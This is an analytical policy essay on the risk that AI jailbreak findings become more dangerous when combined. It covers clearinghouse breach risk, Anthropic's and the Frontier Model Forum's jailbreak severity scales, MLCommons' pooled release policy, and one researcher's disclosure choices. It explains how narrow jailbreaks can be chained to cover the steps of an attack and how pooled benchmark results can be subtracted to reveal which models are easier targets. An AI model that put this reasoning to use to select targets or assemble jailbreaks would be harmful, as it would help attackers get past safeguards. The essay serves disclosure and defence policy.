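A collection of jailbreaks that still work, sorted by model, is also close to the most useful compilation an attacker could get. FLARE-AI avoids creating one by keeping no copies of reports by default, but a clearinghouse that tests combinations would need to store the reports.

A company's private record of unfixed flaws can be stolen. Reuters reported in 2017, citing five former Microsoft employees, that hackers had broken into the company's internal database of software flaws in 2013. The database described serious flaws that Microsoft had yet to fix, and the company had not disclosed the breach. The former employees said Microsoft compared the stolen entries with later attacks and concluded that the attackers could have learned of the flaws elsewhere. Even if that was right, Microsoft was partly lucky, because the thieves had the descriptions before the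 flaws were fixed.

But the Microsoft database belonged to a single vendor, so the breach also shows a risk in the present system. Every developer that runs a bounty already stores jailbreaks for its own models. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached is about 10 per cent, but each breach would expose only that developer's jailbreaks. If a single clearinghouse with the same 2 per cent chance replaced the five stores, a breach would be rarer but would expose all the jailbreaks. The expected number stolen is the same either way. The clearinghouse is therefore worse if jailbreaks are more dangerous together, but better if an attacker needs only one.

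In practice a clearinghouse would probably add a sixth store, since developers would keep their own copies to train their filters. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent more harm through faster fixes and better testing than it risked through a breach. It could reduce that risk by keeping its collection offline and deleting each prompt once all the affected developers have fixed the weakness. That deletion schedule wouldn't work for open-weight models, because copies already downloaded stay vulnerable. For those, the clearinghouse could pass the prompt to the developer for use on the next model and keep only a general description, but then it couldn't test that jailbreak in combination with later ones.

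## How severity ratings and release policies treat combined findings

Developers have to decide how serious each reported jailbreak is, and people who test models have to decide how much of their results to publish. Both usually judge one finding at a time. In 2026, AI companies began writing common rules for rating jailbreaks, after a dispute in which there were no agreed terms for describing a jailbreak.

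### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 to an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyber tasks. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the suspension was brief and resulted from export controls. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the model was available worldwide again by 3 July.

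How dangerous a jailbreak is depends greatly on whether it is narrow. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts universal jailbreaks with those that work for only one or a few prompts (CNAS, 2026). A narrow jailbreak may give an attacker something they could have found with free software, or it may reveal a serious flaw that nobody else knows about. An official who hears only that somebody has jailbroken a powerful model can't tell which of these has happened.

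When Anthropic brought the model back, it noted that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and argued that developers and governments needed consistent terms. It published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks at the same time. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic had an interest in how the scale turned out, because one that scored narrow jailbreaks low would make another suspension harder to justify. That interest doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a reason for others to apply it too.

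### Anthropic's draft scale

Under the draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a running attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

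A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from December 2021. Someone who jailbroke a model into finding the flaw that month would have gained a capability that no other tool offered. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix it soon. They can also raise it if the jailbreak links with other open findings and "the combined risk is materially worse".

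This last provision directly addresses aggregation risk, but Anthropic doesn't specify what the combined risk has to be worse than. Two useful jailbreaks are nearly always worse than one, even when their risks only add up, and raising both ratings in that case would overstate their danger. The provision makes better sense if assessors compare the pair with the sum of their separate risks, as in the formula for aggregation risk.

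The rule about capability gain causes a bigger problem. Suppose techniques A and B each give an attacker nothing beyond what free tools already provide, but together they give expert help with a serious attack. Each scores zero for capability gain, so the scoring stops and each is rated CJS-0. The draft can be read as letting an assessor raise either rating, since every calculated level is only a minimum, or as letting the assessor set both aside for good. Anthropic should make clear in the final version that assessors can raise a CJS-0, because all the added risk from a pair like this comes from combining the techniques.

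Assessors can also use the changing baseline to handle such a pair. If A is already public, they can count it among the attacker's tools and rate B by what the two do together. But A would keep its old rating, because the draft has no step for re-rating it. A developer deciding what to fix would see B as urgent and A as trivial, even though fixing either would stop the combined attack and A might be much easier to fix.

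Assessors can also link only the findings they know about, so they miss confidential reports to other developers. It is unclear whether "open finding" includes techniques in academic papers or only unfixed jailbreaks that somebody has reported.

Discoverability is hard to score for a jailbreak made of public parts. A jailbreak scores lowest if it is confidential and highest if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. But if an attacker can easily find working combinations at random, as FAR.AI did for Grok 4.5, keeping one of them confidential would hardly slow the attacker down, because others would work just as well. Assessors would measure the danger better if they scored the equivalent jailbreak that is easiest to find instead of the specific one they are assessing.

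Anthropic reasonably argues that breadth matters because an attack may need several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to cover them all. Several narrow jailbreaks can also cover them all when combined. Suppose an attack has three steps and each of three jailbreaks covers one. An attacker with any two of them cannot complete the attack, so an assessor who checks findings in pairs will miss the risk. Ten open findings make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, which is a lot to test. A quicker check would be to list the steps of a serious attack, mark which ones the open findings cover, and look closely only when nearly all are covered.

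### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework that rates cyber jailbreaks of any developer's models. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the site had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework. The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3.

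| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can start it and leave it to run |
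| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The assessor combines the scores into a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. A jailbreak with no capability gain may still be harmful, and the forum wants developers to handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

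Kumari says in *Explained* that the ratings are meant to help organisations identify the most serious jailbreaks and fix those first. The forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware reports that the forum advises people not to rely on the ratings until then.

Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari describes a rule for findings that are more dangerous together. The "combined final rating" in the Tom's Hardware account is the sum of one jailbreak's scores, not a rating for several jailbreaks together. Both are press accounts of a technical document, so they don't settle whether version 1.0 has a provision like Anthropic's.

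If it has none, the scope score will miss some dangerous pairs. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to find software flaws and another gets the same model to write malware. Neither can score 3 for scope, because each covers only one kind of attack. Yet an attacker who has both can do everything that a single jailbreak scoring 3 would allow.

Assessors could avoid this by rating the pair as one jailbreak, which would work under either scale as long as somebody had thought to try the two together. Commenters could therefore usefully ask the forum, before 21 December, for a rule on when assessors must try findings together, for example whenever two unfixed findings affect the same model. The forum is better placed than any one developer to apply such a rule because its members have already agreed to share this kind of information. But both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so an assessor with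 two partial findings about biology would still have no guidance.

### MLCommons's release policy

An assessor can raise a severity rating when a new finding turns up, but a publisher can't undo a release, so publishers have to consider beforehand how findings could be combined.

Maple and colleagues found that few benchmark developers weigh the risks of releasing their test materials, and they wrote a policy for their own benchmark. Because nobody can take back a published result, they treated every release as irreversible. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically lead to rather than the harm they would typically expect. This standard is sensible because the document's readers may include a terrorist as well as thousands of engineers.

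For each kind of harm, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible it could be, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also considered how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers were short of information or of materials. A jailbreak result gives little to attackers who already know what to do but can't get the materials.

| Material | What MLCommons makes public |
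|---|---|
| Overall grade and Resilience Gap | A result for each model |
| Results by kind of harm | One result for all eight models together |
| Results by category of attack | One result for all eight models together |
| The automated grader | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates, but not its component models, instructions or thresholds |
| The particular attacks, altered prompts and code | Nothing |

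Only authorised auditors and researchers can examine the rest, under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues suggest ways to make such access fairer. For instance, a researcher could submit a finding with a timestamp to prove later that they had it first, without having to publish it.

Concern about attackers is only part of the reason for pooling the results. A member organisation had argued that results this sensitive must be accurate, and MLCommons plans to publish each model's results by kind of harm and by category of attack once it can give margins of error. Version 1.0 can't give them because the grader makes too many mistakes and answers only yes or no, and because the results for each kind of harm come from only 24 original requests.

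The exception is weapons capable of mass harm. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than a pooled result for these, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and the need for specialist knowledge is the barrier to causing them. Child sexual exploitation is the only category whose content has no lawful use, but MLCommons expects to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts told them this would help the organisations that respond to abuse.

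Because the models were open-weight, developers could block publication of the results only if their licences or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of these did. MLCommons showed its preliminary results and disclosure plans to its working group and outside experts before publishing anything.

### How much pooling hides

Pooled results can reveal more than they appear to. Suppose testers send the same requests to two models, X and Y, in two categories of harm, P and Q, and publish only the totals for each model and each category. X failed 40 times and Y failed 20 times. Together they failed 45 times in P and 15 times in Q. The table shows what a reader can work out from those totals.

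| | Failures in P | Failures in Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 25 to 40 | 0 to 15 | 40 |
| Model Y | 5 to 20 | 0 to 15 | 20 |
| Both models | 45 | 15 | 60 |

X can't have failed more than 15 times in Q, so at least 25 of its 40 failures were in P. Y failed only 20 times altogether, so it can't have failed more than 20 times in P. A reader can therefore work out that X is the weaker model in P, although the testers published no figure for either model in that category.

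Suppose a second team then publishes a report on Y alone, which lists 10 failures in P. Subtraction now shows that X failed 35 times in P and 5 times in Q, and that Y failed 10 times in Q. An attacker interested in Q learns that Y is the easier target there, even though Y did better overall. Neither publication contains X's figures for P or Q, and the second team may never have tested X.

Individual results are harder to work out from the totals in real benchmarks. With eight models and eleven kinds of harm there are 88 results, and someone who knows the total for each model and each kind of harm would still need 70 of them, (8 − 1) × (11 − 1), to fill in the grid. But an attacker doesn't need the whole grid. If other reports gave the weapons results for seven of the eight models, the attacker could work out the eighth by subtraction from the pooled figure. The answer is exact only if every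 report used the same requests, attacks and definition of failure; otherwise it is an estimate, which may be poor.

Other publishers may print the results that MLCommons withholds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often single attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed against each of 54 named models. The figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 were 5.7 per cent for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological ones. Like MLCommons, Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private, but it publishes these results for each model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also names the models it compares. MLCommons therefore protects very little by pooling its weapons results for any model that these publishers also cover.

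MLCommons could also give away a weapons result through its own later releases. Suppose it publishes a model's overall failure rate and its rates for ten of the eleven kinds of harm, leaving out weapons, and all eleven count equally towards the overall rate. If the overall rate is 20 per cent and the ten published rates average 19 per cent, the missing one is:

11 × 20 − 10 × 19 = 30 per cent

Statistical offices have the same problem with tables about small groups of firms or people, and often solve it by withholding a second figure or rounding. Rounding would work well here, because if MLCommons rounded every rate to the nearest whole per cent, the missing rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 40 per cent. Defenders would lose almost nothing, since the grader makes so many errors that differences of less than one point mean little.

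MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses a cruder solution, which is to remove the models' names. Anyone who can run a similar test on the likely models may be able to work out which result belongs to which. Removing the names also means that a hospital choosing a chatbot can't use the grades, because it doesn't know which model received which grade.

### Barton-Cooper's decision

Rich Barton-Cooper had to make this kind of decision without a consortium to consult. He had planned to release some research software but noticed that part of it could easily become a universal jailbreak. He withheld the jailbreak, started reporting it to developers in September 2025, and later published a redacted account of how well it worked. He worried that even the redacted account might help someone build a similar attack, and he explained why he published it anyway.

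One of his reasons was that the account contained no new techniques, because other people had already published every part of the jailbreak. But he also says that a combination can work even where developers may have prepared for each technique separately. If so, knowing which techniques work together is new information, even if the techniques are old. Quist's similar argument that unclassified items can't add up to a secret has the same weakness.

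He left out the prompt and the details of how he combined the techniques, but he named the techniques in general terms and cited their sources. That could shorten an attacker's search considerably. An attacker who knows 67 techniques and has heard that some set of three works would have 47,905 possible sets to try. If told the right three, the attacker would only have to work out how to combine them, though that may still be difficult. The actual reduction would be smaller, because many other sets would probably work too.

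Barton-Cooper also wanted defenders and the public to learn quickly that such jailbreaks still succeed against current models. This is a stronger reason, because some developers had fixed the problem while others kept releasing new models without addressing it. He published results for each model and each kind of harm, the level of detail that MLCommons withholds. Naming the models puts pressure on the slow developers but also shows attackers which models to try.

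His other reasons were the precautions he had taken. He had tried to warn every affected developer before publishing, and he gave the full prompt to those he could reach. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can apply for an unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. This is similar to MLCommons's controlled access, except that one person has to decide who qualifies. Complete secrecy would have had limited value anyway, because someone else had independently developed a similar jailbreak.

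His decision looks right for models whose developers could have fixed the problem and hadn't, because publicity was one of the few ways he had left to get it fixed. It is harder to defend for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. He could have kept most of the public benefit by reporting that a combination of known techniques had worked, without naming any of them, although other researchers then couldn't have checked his claim that none was new.

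### Who is responsible for the sum

Barton-Cooper thought something was missing from a system in which an independent researcher had to settle these questions himself. The two severity scales wouldn't have settled them. They help a developer decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but a researcher who knows a jailbreak is critical still doesn't know how much to publish about it.

None of these rules requires anyone to consider what the publications reveal together. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor may raise the rating of linked findings but doesn't have to look for links. MLCommons takes responsibility for its own materials and consults widely about them, but its release policy has no step for comparing them with what other organisations have published. Gray Swan and FAR.AI each published only their own results.

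One solution would be to make the last publisher responsible. Once the totals were public, only the second team could have kept X's figures hidden. But that team may never have heard of the pooled table, and its result for Y is a legitimate finding. A strict rule would also be easy to abuse. A company could publish pooled totals for its own models, then control what others published by objecting that any independent figure would let readers work out the rest.

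A fairer rule would require less of the last publisher. Before releasing results, a team could look for earlier publications about the same models and kinds of harm. If combining a figure with those publications would reveal something more harmful than the figure alone, the team could round or delay the figure without having to suppress the finding. This check would take an afternoon for a benchmark and perhaps an hour for a single report, and it would catch the simplest cases.

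The first publisher can do more, and more easily, by assuming that somebody will eventually publish the complementary figure. Suppose the original testers had given the category totals only as ranges, 40 to 50 failures for P and 10 to 20 for Q. When the second team published Y's 10 failures in P, a reader could have concluded only that X had between 30 and 40 failures in P. Neither team would have needed to know about the other.
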